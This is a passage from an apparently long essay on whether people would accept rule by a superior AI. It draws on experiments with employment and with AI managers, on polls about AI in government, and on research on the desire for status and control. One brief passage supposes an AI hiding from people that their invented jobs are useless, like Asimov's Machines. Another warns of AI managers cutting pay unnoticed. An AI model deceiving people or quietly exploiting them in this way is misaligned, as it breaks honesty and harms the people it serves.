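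Later in the book, Fukuyama answers more confidently that people with no just cause left to fight for will fight against the just cause out of boredom, and that if they live in peace and prosperity, they will struggle against those too. His example is the students who rebelled in Paris in 1968. He was writing about democracies, but his prediction might apply even better to the central case, where an AI provides the peace and prosperity and has already won the worthwhile struggles.

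In *Boredom at the End of History, Part I*, Fukuyama limits the claim to "certain human beings" and treats discontent in today's rich democracies as support for it. The evidence is weak, because he also says these democracies have failed to deliver the equal treatment they promised, and their citizens may be angry about that instead.

Fukuyama's examples of dictatorships in the book have a similar problem. He argues that people who cared only about comfort would have been happy to live in Franco's Spain or in South Korea under military rule, but that people also want governments to treat them as adults. Those regimes also imprisoned their opponents, so opposition to them cannot show how people would respond to a ruler who harmed nobody.

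Another explanation of revolt, which Fukuyama gives in a debate quoted by UnHerd, is that revolutions come from middle-class people whose education has led them to expect opportunities that the political or economic system then blocks. On that account, the people most likely to rebel would be those like a chemist who trained for ten years for a career that an AI made pointless. This risk might decline as fewer people trained for such careers, whereas boredom could affect every generation.

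### Which purposes would remain?

Superintelligence might eventually make even hobbies seem futile. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which AI has gone well and human effort no longer has any practical use. According to Calum Chace's summary of the book, Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people have no jobs but can still have fun, be creative and do unpaid work they enjoy. In deep redundancy, AI makes even gardening, exercise and collecting antiques feel pointless. Parenting might also become redundant, because robots could be better parents.

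Bostrom proposes what he calls five rings of defence against futility. According to The Independent, one is cognitive enhancement, which could give people new kinds of experience and a deeper appreciation of nature or physics. Another is artificial purpose, such as climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do but climbers still find meaningful. People could also find purpose in their ties to others, for example by caring for a loved one or making a gift by hand.

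Personal relationships are the most secure of these sources of usefulness, because what people value in them often depends on who provides it. Suppose a task is worth *a* when an AI does it and *h* when a particular person does it, plus a further *p* to the recipient because it came from her. She is useful to the recipient only if *h* + *p* is greater than *a*. As the AI improves, *a* rises and she is useful for fewer tasks. A surgeon would stop being useful early, because hardly any patient cares enough about who removes his appendix to accept a higher risk. A letter from an old friend would keep nearly all its value, because a better letter from an AI would not be from the friend.

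Parenting falls in between. Most children would presumably want their own mother even if a robot were more patient. But a mother who knew the robot would raise a healthier child might wonder whether she was keeping the job for her own sake. Chace adds that parenting could fill only a small part of a very long life.

A 2024 review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, objects that Bostrom asks his question about people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies. The reviewer finds Bostrom's brief mention that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose a stronger argument than his main ones. If the need to be needed varies that much between cultures, it may not be a fixed part of human nature. Bostrom also considers people who could edit their own minds to escape the despair of being useless.

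### Paid work and free money

The best way to test whether people need more than money is to give some of them a job and others the same income without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh (*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022). The refugees had fled mass killings in Myanmar, and Bangladesh barred them from formal jobs. In the month before the study, 11 per cent had worked, and 78 per cent had symptoms of depression.

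The researchers randomly assigned whole blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. Refugees in the work group recorded what their neighbours were doing for about two and a half hours a day, about three days a week, and earned 150 taka for each day they worked. The researchers told them that the data would help aid organisations provide better services. The cash group received the same weekly total, 450 taka (about $5), for answering a five-minute survey. A control group answered the same survey for 50 taka.

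Work improved an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash improved it by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The index combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth. Workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic and reported fewer days of illness.

At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70 per cent were willing to do it for nothing, and more than half preferred working unpaid to receiving 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's entire savings, for a short survey. These people gave up money they badly needed in order to have something to do, so their choice is the closest thing in this research to a price for one part of the loss of status. But the price probably reflects how little else there was to do in the camp, and a richer person with an orchestra and a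 sailing club nearby might pay much less for work.

Hussam and colleagues also examined why the work helped. Workers felt worse the more days had passed since their last shift, so having the title of employee wasn't enough. A fixed schedule made no difference, and neither the social side of the job nor its value to the community seemed to explain much. What changed most clearly was how valuable people felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher within their families if they worked but lower if they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. This explanation is tentative because the study was not designed to isolate these causes.

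If this is right, though, people may not be content with an AI that provides for everyone. Families in the cash group received as much money as families in the work group, yet the men did not feel as valuable. They seem to have wanted to be the reason their families had the money, and such an AI would take that away. Work made a large difference even though hardly anyone in the camp had a job, which suggests that men would mind losing this role even if none of their neighbours earned a living either.

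The experiment is more encouraging about invented roles, because the job benefited people even though the researchers had created it for the study. They also cite a finding that 94 per cent of workers in jobs that sociologists regard as useless or alienating found their work meaningful. Yudkowsky may therefore be too pessimistic about how easily people find purpose. However, the refugees had been told that their work was useful. A bystander would know that the AI could count his neighbours more accurately without him, and he might not enjoy the job for more than a week. If the AI hid this from him, it would be deceiving him as Asimov's Machines deceived people.

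### Marienthal and comfortable idleness

Eight weeks is also too short to show what happens when a whole community has no work for years. The classic study of this took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on a textile factory. Paul Lazarsfeld, one of the researchers, reported that the factory had been closed for three years and that only eighty people still had work. His team kept records on 478 families. They also collected life histories of 62 people, detailed time sheets from 80 and meal records from 40 families (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

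The villagers had unlimited free time but did little with it. Henry Beaumont's abstract of the study notes that newspapers went unread and nobody used the free library. The psychologist Oscar Oeser reports that 88 of 100 men carried no watch and people were late even for meals. The researchers classed 69 per cent of families as resigned, 23 per cent as unbroken and 8 per cent as broken or apathetic. The main thesis in the English edition of Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* is a vicious circle in which people with fewer opportunities come to want less and then stop using the opportunities they still have.

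This resembles the passivity Mill expected under a good despot, but the villagers, unlike Mill's subjects, were not comfortable. They depended on unemployment benefit, which some had already lost, and people stole cats and dogs for food. Poverty and worry alone could explain much of their apathy. One woman, however, said she wanted her factory job back for more than the money, because she did not feel really alive alone at home.

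Marienthal also counts against Fukuyama's prediction. People there had lost their work and much of their income, which gave them far more reason to fight than boredom would. Most became resigned instead, and some settled old feuds. This suggests that people who feel useless may be less likely to rebel than people who feel angry, though one village cannot show how a nation would react.

Retired people are a better comparison for the central case, because many of them have a secure income and no job. Many enjoy retirement, which is strong evidence that people can be happy without paid work. But a retired teacher may feel that she has earned her rest, and she can still look after her grandchildren or help at a food bank. A lottery winner who leaves his job also differs from a bystander, since he chose to leave and could go back. Neither has to live knowing that a machine would do anything useful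 better. People who have never worked because they inherited wealth are a slightly closer comparison, but they usually have high status and often considerable influence.

### What a superior AI would take away

The refugees and the villagers had no work, no way of being useful, and little influence over events, so we can't tell from their unhappiness which of these three things people need. A superior AI would not take all three away to the same extent.

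People who are provided for but not needed could still have plenty of work, if work means sustained effort with a standard to meet. Someone could spend a year building a boat, with a teacher to criticise the joints and a launch date to meet. Retirement and amateur sport suggest that people can enjoy effort without pay. The evidence from the refugee camp is less clear, because counting neighbours there combined effort with a purpose, and the refugees might not have enjoyed it as a hobby.

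People would lose much more of their usefulness, except where someone cares that a particular person did the task. The AI could preserve some of the rest by refusing to do certain jobs, as Yudkowsky's first option would require. Refusing to make furniture would do little harm, but if the AI refused to practice medicine, patients would die so that doctors could feel needed, and few doctors would want that. The AI could therefore most easily leave people the jobs in which being needed means least. For most people, the important question may be whether family and friends are enough, and the camp study gives some reason to think that family matters more than the wider community.

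People would lose almost all influence over large events if the AI always had the final say. Neither study measures how much people want this kind of influence, because a factory worker in Marienthal had no control over the textile market even when she had a job. Most people have never had much of it and might not miss it. The loss would mainly affect politicians, leading scientists, generals and company founders. They are a small minority, but they have the most experience in persuading others to follow them.

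## What do people say about AI in charge, and how do they act under it?

Surveys and experiments on putting AI in charge seem to conflict. Most people surveyed say they don't want an AI as their ruler or boss, but people given an AI boss in experiments mostly carry on working as before.

### Help with decisions, but no ruler

The Collective Intelligence Project is a nonprofit that collects public views on AI and passes them to governments and AI companies. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, reported in August 2026, it asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them.

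Only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to decide for them, so people were rejecting being governed by anyone, not just by AI. Yet most of them already live under officials and representatives who decide things for them, and they put up with it. We therefore learn much more from their answers about what they would like best than about what they would refuse to live with.

Another question came closer to the central case, because participants had to assume that an AI decides more accurately than humans. Still, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. Few surveys try to separate dislike of the role from fear of mistakes in this way. The separation is only partial, since people can accept a premise while answering a question without believing it. Participants could also reasonably doubt the intentions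 of a very accurate AI, and worry that it would work for the company that built it.

The participants themselves gave another explanation. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because it affects them and doesn't affect the AI. This reason would be weaker against the AI in the central case, which has its own projects and would have a stake in the rules, but hardly anyone would be reassured to learn that an AI ruling them had its own interests.

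People were more willing to hand over limited control. About 31 per cent were comfortable with an AI writing their arguments and 27 per cent with an AI presenting them, but fewer than 10 per cent would send one to a meeting in their place. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person. The survey suggests that many people, like Sparks and Jayaram, distinguish between writing a rule and applying one, which is what a red-light camera does.

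When the Project asked participants what kind of help they wanted with civic decisions, more chose AI than chose a human in every area it listed, so they did not simply dislike machines. On how to spend local taxes, for example, 47.8 per cent chose AI and 28 per cent chose a human.

The Project acknowledges that its sample is limited. It recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. Younger people have been more open to AI in government in some other polls, so refusal might be firmer in a sample of all ages, though that is a guess.

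### A figure attached to two questions

In the same survey, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 32.9 per cent of them thought an AI could do better than their politicians and still didn't choose to be governed by it. These views are consistent, because someone can think an AI would decide better than her member of parliament and that she would decide better than either.

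The Collective Intelligence Project published a higher figure in 2025, 58 per cent, but attached it to two different questions. *Democracy and AI* (2025), the Project's review of its year, reports that 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. A person could believe that AI would make better decisions and still trust their representatives more.

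A third publication, the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, suggests how the confusion arose. According to one heading, people trust chatbots more than their representatives, but the text under it is about the question on better decisions, which the Project asked in three rounds between March and August 2025. Where the snapshot does compare levels of trust, as it does for chatbots and faith leaders, it subtracts one percentage from another, which can't show what share of people trust one more than the other. So the 58 per cent most likely belongs to the question about decisions, and the line about trust is a loose paraphrase of it, though only the raw answers could settle this.

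The 2025 question seems to have been about local representatives in particular, and the participants were different, so the two figures don't show that agreement fell from 58 to 36.6 per cent in a year. Participants in the ninth round were also asked to reason through a long set of questions about democracy, which may have made them more protective of it.

In the 2025 rounds, only 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. If the 58 per cent figure is right, that is about half the share who think an AI would decide better than their local politicians. Showing people that an AI governs well would therefore not be enough to make them accept its authority.

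### Polls that found support

Some polls have found far more enthusiasm. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*, a Greek news report, says that 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. The headline overstates this result, because the question was about replacing only some of the members.

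Support also varied widely between countries. In Spain 66 per cent were in favour and in Italy 59 per cent, while in the United Kingdom 69 per cent were against. Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. If IE University divided its sample evenly, it had about 250 people in each country, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points. Germany, with 54 per cent against, could then have been evenly split, but the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom is too large to be due to chance.

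A more radical proposal also did fairly well among young Americans. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, which the company ran with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The Heartland Institute's *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025) prints the question, in which the pollsters mention recent advances in AI and say that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. They then ask whether, if AI continues to improve, the voter would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions." Forty-one per cent said yes, 49 per cent said no and 10 per cent were not sure.

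In the same poll, according to Rasmussen Reports, 36 per cent of young voters said they would let an AI determine Americans' individual rights, including speech, religion and property, and 35 per cent said they would let one control the world's largest militaries to reduce casualties. The individual rights in question are close to Pettit's basic liberties.

But opposition was more intense than support. About 35 per cent were strongly against giving an AI control of policy, and about 20 per cent were strongly for it. Intensity matters more than the totals for predicting conflict, because people with strong feelings are more likely to act on them.

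*Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara) asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and about AI or robots that make the decisions instead of them. People in both countries were cautious, but they preferred help to replacement, and resistance to replacement was especially strong in Britain. The British were also among the most reluctant in another survey that asked different questions, so the wording of the questions probably doesn't fully explain their reluctance.

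### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the different alternatives the questions offered. The Collective Intelligence Project let people choose to make decisions themselves, and most of those who answered chose that option or something close to it. IE University and Rasmussen offered politicians as the alternative to AI. A voter who gives her representative's seat to an AI never held that power herself, and if she thinks her representative is useless, she may not feel that she is losing anything.

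The American question also prompted this comparison. Its introduction described many Americans as unhappy with politicians, which gave people a reason to say yes just before they answered. It gave them no matching reason to say no, such as the chance that the AI might serve whoever built it. Support might well have been lower without the introduction, but a pollster would have to ask each version to half of a sample to find out by how much.

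The people who ran these polls favour distrust as an explanation. Oscar Jonsson, one of the main researchers on the IE University survey, said that people's belief in democracy has declined over decades and that few people know their member of parliament or what that member is doing. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute told The Washington Times (2025) that young voters overwhelmingly believe the current system is failing them economically and politically.

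Distrust probably explains some of the support for AI in politics. But in surveys by Pickering and colleagues, people who trusted their government more were also more supportive of AI in parliament, and in Japan so were those who trusted other people more. Distrust also seems a poor explanation in China, where people usually tell pollsters that they trust their government (though they may be careful about what they say). Perhaps some people favour AI in politics as a way to get rid of politicians, while others trust the state to introduce it responsibly and keep it in check.

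If so, the two groups would react differently to a superior AI. The first group might be loyal to it for as long as they remembered the politicians, but people born under the AI would have no such memory to compare it with. The second group's support depends on a human government being able to overrule the AI, and in the central case none can.

Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI, a new study* (2025) reports that the researchers attribute the caution they found to concerns about legitimacy. In their view, voters care about how the government reaches a decision as well as the result, and they want a visible chain of people who answer for it. This is hard to distinguish from a wish for rank or control in a survey, but a voter who wants a human to blame may not care whether she personally has a say.

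Neither the IE University proposal nor the Rasmussen question, as reported, mentions whether people could later take the power back. Quite possibly, many who said yes were imagining an AI that voters could dismiss, like a civil servant, rather than a ruler they couldn't remove.

### An AI as a boss

Work is a better subject for surveys than government in one respect, because people know what it is like to have a boss. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults between 19 and 23 March 2026, 80 per cent said they would be unwilling to have a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned their tasks and schedules. Fifteen per cent said they would be willing.

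The same poll asked people to suppose it had been proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted a human and an AI together. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, takes this as a sign of how little people trust AI. It might equally be good sense, since two readers can catch things that one would miss. The 14 per cent who would rely on a human alone are a clearer case of objecting to the AI's role, because on the terms of the question they would accept a worse reading to keep it out. Someone would answer this way if she minded the AI's role more than the loss *L* from a worse decision. But these respondents may instead not have believed that the AI was more accurate.

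Many people would refuse an AI supervisor, and part of the reason seems to be what other people would think of them. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five preregistered studies on this. In the first, 229 full-time workers in the United States rated how much status their job gave them in the eyes of others, and then how much it would give them if an AI replaced their boss. The average fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a scale from one to seven.

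Later studies tested why people give lower status to jobs managed by algorithms. In one, 802 people read about a remote job in data management, either for themselves or for a colleague, with either a person or an algorithm in charge. They gave the job lower status when an algorithm was in charge, whether the job was theirs or the colleague's. They also thought the work was simpler. Jago and colleagues argue that the job loses status because people assume an algorithm can manage only simple tasks, so anyone who answers to one must have a simple job. The statistics are consistent with this, but as the researchers acknowledge about an earlier study in the series, the effect could also run the other way, with low status making the work seem simple.

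In the last study, 202 people worked under a manager that was always the same software, built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The researchers told half of them that it was a person. Participants had to think of a name for a new coffee shop. The manager criticised their first idea, asked for a better one and scored it out of 50, with a bonus for the best. Those who believed their manager was an algorithm thought the company saw them as lower in status, both before the task and after receiving competent, personal feedback.

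This is the best evidence so far that people lose status when an AI is in charge, because only the label differed. The effect is modest, about half a point or less on a seven-point scale in the studies that asked about jobs, and it was only marginally significant in one of the five. The workers thought other people, such as colleagues or an employer, would look down on them for having an AI boss; they weren't complaining that the machine ranked above them.

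This loss of status might disappear under a superior AI. Having an algorithm as a boss marks a job as simple only while important jobs have human bosses. If the AI managed surgeons and judges as well as warehouse staff, having it as a boss would not distinguish one worker from another. People at the top would have the most to lose, because they now have no boss or a distinguished one. The transition could be worse than the final arrangement, since the first workers to get AI managers would bear a stigma that later ones would not.

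Workers who attributed more of a mind to AI also expected to lose somewhat less status under it, which fits this more hopeful reading. The result depended on which questions the researchers counted, and they hesitate to draw strong conclusions from it. But if it holds, an AI that seemed like an individual would embarrass people less in front of others, even if it made them feel more inferior to the AI, as Kolodny's theory suggests.

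Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological Reactions to Human Versus Robotic Job Replacement*, asked people to think about workers losing their jobs to other workers or to robots. People tended to prefer a human replacement when someone else was losing the job, but a robot when the job was their own. The researchers found that losing a job to a robot threatened people's sense of their own worth less than losing it to another person, but worried them more about their economic future, because a robot can make a skill obsolete everywhere at once.

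The central case removes the economic worry and leaves only the milder blow to self-worth. This supports the suggestion that Berlin's foreign administrator hurt his subjects because he was human like them, and that a machine in his place might hurt them less. It also shows how unreliable people's answers about workers in general can be. A poll on whether robots should replace workers would record an objection that many respondents wouldn't have in their own case.

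### Working under an AI for less money

None of these studies shows what people do when an AI treats them worse than a human would. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested this in a small workplace they set up inside Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. They recruited 382 people who already played the game, so each had a fair idea of their own skill. The job was to make an iron pickaxe within ten minutes while the manager's avatar watched, and each worker did it three times.

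After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player and paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Workers then said how fair the rating was, and before the next attempt they reported how motivated they felt. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager: a skilled human player, a human who received an AI's recommendation, an AI that rated people by how quickly they advanced through the steps towards a pickaxe, or an AI trained on ratings that experienced online workers had given to recorded games.

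Human managers were generous and rated 46 per cent of attempts as advanced, compared with 1 per cent for the AI that measured progress. The AI paid workers an average of 18 cents a round, while the human managers paid 29. Yet its workers and the others considered their treatment equally fair, and Dong and colleagues found no credible sign that the motivation of the AI's workers fell.

One proposed explanation is a weaker emotional response. Under a human manager, workers who got a lower rating than they had given themselves thought it unfair, and those who got a higher one thought it very fair. Under this AI, a disappointing rating made much less difference to how fair they thought it was. People may feel disrespected when a person marks them down but see a program's rating as only a measurement. When a human delivered ratings that the AI had influenced, workers again judged fairness by whether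 the rating matched their own.

The other AI was harsher, rating nearly half of all attempts as beginner's work and cutting pay by 60 per cent. Its workers did think this unfair, and their motivation dropped. Dong and colleagues suggest that some AI managers cross a threshold at which management begins to feel like coercion. The two systems differed in how they judged people as well as in how much they cut pay (40 versus 60 per cent), so the size of the cut may not explain why their workers reacted differently.

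The finding on motivation is also weaker than the paper's title suggests, and less certain than the finding on fairness. The estimated change in motivation was −0.07 for the milder AI (95 per cent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.05) and −0.14 for the harsher one (−0.26 to −0.01). The milder AI's interval extends to −0.20, so the experiment doesn't show that this AI didn't harm motivation. The two intervals also overlap a great deal, so the experiment gives little evidence that the AIs differed in their effect on motivation.

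Another reason for caution is that each worker met only one kind of manager and could not talk to other workers. The researchers could see the 40 per cent pay cut by comparing the groups, but the workers could not. They knew only that their ratings were lower than they had hoped. People in real jobs find out what others earn, and conflict often begins when they do.

An earlier experiment, which involved no pay cut, also found little reaction to an algorithmic manager. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* describes a study of 504 people doing paid tasks on an online labour market. Those under an algorithmic manager were no less committed than those under a human, and they thought the algorithm just as fair. They were also no more motivated and did not perform better. These results fall between those of two other kinds of research the Institute describes.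 People who only imagine an algorithmic boss tend to be pessimistic, while employees at companies that already use one often report more positive attitudes.

One group in the Institute's research was much less relaxed. In two studies with 2,449 people in the United States and Britain, the Institute asked about AI that would decide on welfare payments faster than human officials but might make more mistakes. Most people were willing to trade some accuracy for speed. A minority, made up of older people on low incomes and people who claimed welfare, had very pessimistic views of the AI however well it performed. If a superior AI provided for everybody, the whole population would be in the same position as these claimants.

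### What people choose when the choice counts

People may tolerate a manager they would not choose. In some experiments, participants could decide whether an AI would have power over them, and their choice affected what they earned.

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, had participants earn money in three ways: by luck in a coin toss, by effort in counting zeros, and by talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. A third party then divided the earnings of each pair of participants. Each participant could ask for this third party to be a human or an algorithm, and if the two disagreed, chance decided between their choices. The human had nothing to gain from the decision, and the algorithm imitated choices people had made in an earlier study.

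How much luck or effort should count had no correct answer, so by Berlin's argument nobody could be an expert judge of it. More than 64 per cent of participants asked for the algorithm, although earlier research had found that people particularly dislike algorithms in moral matters. The experiment also tested whether they did so because they feared a biased human. In some versions, the human could see which painting each participant had chosen, and so might favour people who shared his taste. This made no real difference to how many people preferred the algorithm.

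Most people had asked for the algorithm, but those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to want it, perhaps because they expected a human to recognise what they deserved. Participants were also slightly more satisfied with the decisions that humans made, whatever the decision was. They were angriest about divisions that followed no principle of fairness at all, whoever had made them.

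Jago and colleagues found a similarly surprising result in their research on status. They let about 200 people who were not working full-time choose between real remote job postings with a human manager and postings with an algorithm as manager. The participants had just said that the algorithm would lower their status, yet 51 per cent asked to see its jobs. The study took place during the pandemic, when work was scarce, and looking at an advertisement did not commit them to anything, but the expected loss of status still did not deter most of them from looking.

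In *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms (2023)*, the players of an investment game could keep their money or share it for everyone's benefit. An AI designed a rule for dividing the proceeds, and the rule won a majority vote among the players. This is encouraging for the kind of technocracy Sætra defends, but it provides little evidence about subordination, because the players could still vote on the rule.

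The Max Planck Institute has designed a stricter test, in which players contribute to a common fund and a human or algorithmic manager can punish those who give too little. After playing under one type of manager, players choose which type should have the sole power to punish. Those who chose the AI would be voluntarily submitting to something that could hurt them, as subjects submit to a state. The Institute lists the project as ongoing and reports simulations of how the AI would perform, but no figures on what players choose.

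All these choices are between one decision-maker and another, whereas *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured what people would pay to keep a decision for themselves. Each participant controlled a project that affected her own earnings and another person's. She could make the decision herself or hand it over, and she stated the least effort the other person would have to put in before she would let him decide. At that level of effort, she found keeping the decision and giving it away equally attractive. The researchers later offered her the possible winnings from each option as a plain lottery, with no decision attached, and measured what each lottery was worth to her.

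A participant who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally, but most did not. On average, participants would hand over the decision only if the winnings from doing so were about a sixth higher. To them, $10 from their own decision was worth about as much as $11.70 from another person's.

This is close to a direct measurement of the control component in the status cost *c*, and it supports the first step of the simple argument for conflict, that people want control for its own sake. It also suggests that the value they place on control can be modest. If a sixth were the right figure for a whole way of life, an AI that doubled people's welfare would more than make up for their loss of self-government. But nobody knows whether the figure holds at that scale. Someone who hands over one decision in a laboratory keeps all their others, and people might mind each further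 loss more than the last. The other party in the experiment was also a person, so people could mind giving way to an AI more or less than the figure suggests.

### Refusal in words and compliance in practice

In Quinnipiac's poll, 80 per cent of Americans said they would not work under an AI, yet the people who worked under one in Dong and colleagues' experiment barely reacted, even for less pay. The simplest explanation is that the two studies sampled different people. Quinnipiac telephoned a sample of all adults. Dong and colleagues recruited Minecraft players who had volunteered for an online experiment, 70 per cent of them male and with an average age of about 26. Many of these players might have been willing from the start, like 15 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents. No study here asked people whether they would accept an AI boss, then gave them one for a long time and compared their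 answers with their behaviour.

People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions, as the Max Planck Institute's comparison suggests, but they don't seem to be wrong about everything. In the coffee shop study, the same people gave their views before and after, and they felt as low in status afterwards as they had expected to. Together, the two findings suggest that an AI manager does make people feel lower in status, but that they keep working anyway. That would be unsurprising, since most people have at some time kept working for a boss they found humiliating.

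This kind of compliance isn't consent. The Minecraft experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and people can tolerate a lot for that long. The nurse whom an AI scores after every shift has to bear it for years, and her reaction might build up or wear off. The experiments are too short to show which, or how stable the preference is over a lifetime. The workers in Minecraft also couldn't complain to one another, which Dong and colleagues list among the limits of their study. They note that workers on real platforms have gamed the software, stopped using it or organised against it.

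The experiments also involved much weaker subordination than the central case does, and no participant was in a position like that of the seventy-year-old man whom an AI forbids to climb his mountain. A researcher or company ran every AI manager, the participants had agreed to take part, and the arrangement ended the same day.

Within those limits, the contrast counts against the simple argument for conflict. The last step of that argument infers what people will fight for from what they want, but here strongly stated objections did not reliably lead people to put even slightly less effort into their work. Anyone who predicts a revolt from polls needs a further reason to think people would act on their answers.

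The same evidence is less comforting about how an AI would treat people. Human employers and rulers learn how far they can go partly from the anger they provoke. If people get less angry at a machine, an AI could take a lot from them before anyone objected, which is why Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation". In the central case the AI isn't trying to exploit anyone, so people's weaker anger would make life calmer, but their calm would be poor evidence that the AI was treating them well.

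Surveys are probably a better guide to how people would vote than to how they would work. A worker who refuses an AI boss may lose her income, but a voter who opposes AI rule risks almost nothing, and voting, like answering a survey, is a way of stating an opinion. The 65.8 per cent who say that an AI should never write everyone's rules would risk least by acting on that view while elections still decide who writes them.

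## Are human preferences about rank and control stable?

Everyone who answered those surveys grew up under human governments and human bosses. If we use their answers to predict how people would behave under a superior AI, we assume that people would still want the same things. The simple argument for conflict relies on this assumption in its second step, which is that the wants for rank and control are stable.

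Calling a preference for rank or control "stable" can mean three things. The preference is universal if people in every kind of society have it. It is persistent if it stays as strong when conditions change, so that a woman minds the AI's rule as much after thirty years as she did at the start, and her grandchildren mind it as much as she did. It has a fixed object if people keep wanting the same thing. The object matters because someone who wants her neighbours to look up to her can have that under an AI that outranks them all, but someone who wants nothing to rank above her cannot. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

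### The desire for status

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people want status for its own sake. Abraham Maslow thought so in 1943, but several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. Money and power, which often bring status, also only weakly predict happiness. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviewed research from psychology, anthropology, economics, public health and other fields to settle the question.

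They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference people give to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. Money and power are not status on this definition, so the findings about them don't count against the desire for status. A supervisor who got his job through his uncle may have power over people who look down on him, and in one university research group from the 1950s, technical skill earned respect but income did not.

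Anderson and colleagues found that people's happiness, self-esteem and health seem to depend on how much others respect them. People also keep track of their standing, seek out groups that offer them more of it, and react strongly when they feel it is threatened. All this held across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, which is good evidence that the desire for respect is universal. Happy and healthy people may find it easier to win respect, which could explain some of the connection, but not why people work so hard for it.

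Anderson and colleagues reviewed research on status and deliberately left out research on power and dominance, so their review can't show that people everywhere want control.

If people respect those who can help them, as their definition implies, and an AI can help better with almost everything, patients have less reason to look up to their doctor. People might want respect as much as ever but find fewer reasons to give it. This effect may be limited, because which abilities are useful depends on the group. Anderson and colleagues point out that athletic ability earns respect in a sports team but not among engineers, and a choir could presumably go on admiring its best tenor.

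In a laboratory experiment with 226 people, *Striving for superiority* found that participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. If that is typical, an AI could not satisfy people by honouring them all equally. But the result suggests that people want to be ahead of one another, which an AI that ranks above all of them doesn't prevent.

### Bands that would not have a master

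The best-known evidence on control comes from small nomadic bands of hunter-gatherers. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed other anthropologists' accounts of such bands and of small tribes. He found that they had no rulers, and that staying that way took constant work.

According to Boehm, some people in every band try to dominate the others, and the others unite to stop them. They begin with gossip and cool greetings, then move to criticism and ridicule. If that fails, they may disobey or desert a leader, refuse to speak to an offender, expel him or, in the worst cases, kill him. Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak jointly dominate the strong. When an anthropologist asked a man of the !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari Desert, about their headmen, he replied that "each of us is headman over himself."

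These bands did have leaders, whom they expected to be wise, even-tempered and extremely generous. Among the Assiniboin of North America, the chief tended to be the poorest man in camp. But leaders could not give orders. The AI in the central case would meet the expectation of generosity better than any chief, but it would give orders every day.

Boehm thinks that humans lived like this for thousands of generations, until about twelve thousand years ago. If he is right, the dislike of a master is very old, but it might still not survive a change of government. He holds that people are disposed to dominate and to submit as well as to resent domination, and that circumstances affect which disposition prevails. He needs this claim to explain why people began to live in chiefdoms and kingdoms about five thousand years ago, and why public opinion in chiefdoms readily accepted strong authority.

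The evidence has other weaknesses, some of which Boehm acknowledges. Good descriptions were scarce, so he used any useful source he could find instead of drawing a careful sample, although he also looked for small societies that did have powerful rulers. The equality he describes is mainly among heads of households, who were usually men. These men could have considerable authority over their wives, and a band might tolerate bullying within a family that it would not tolerate elsewhere in the group.

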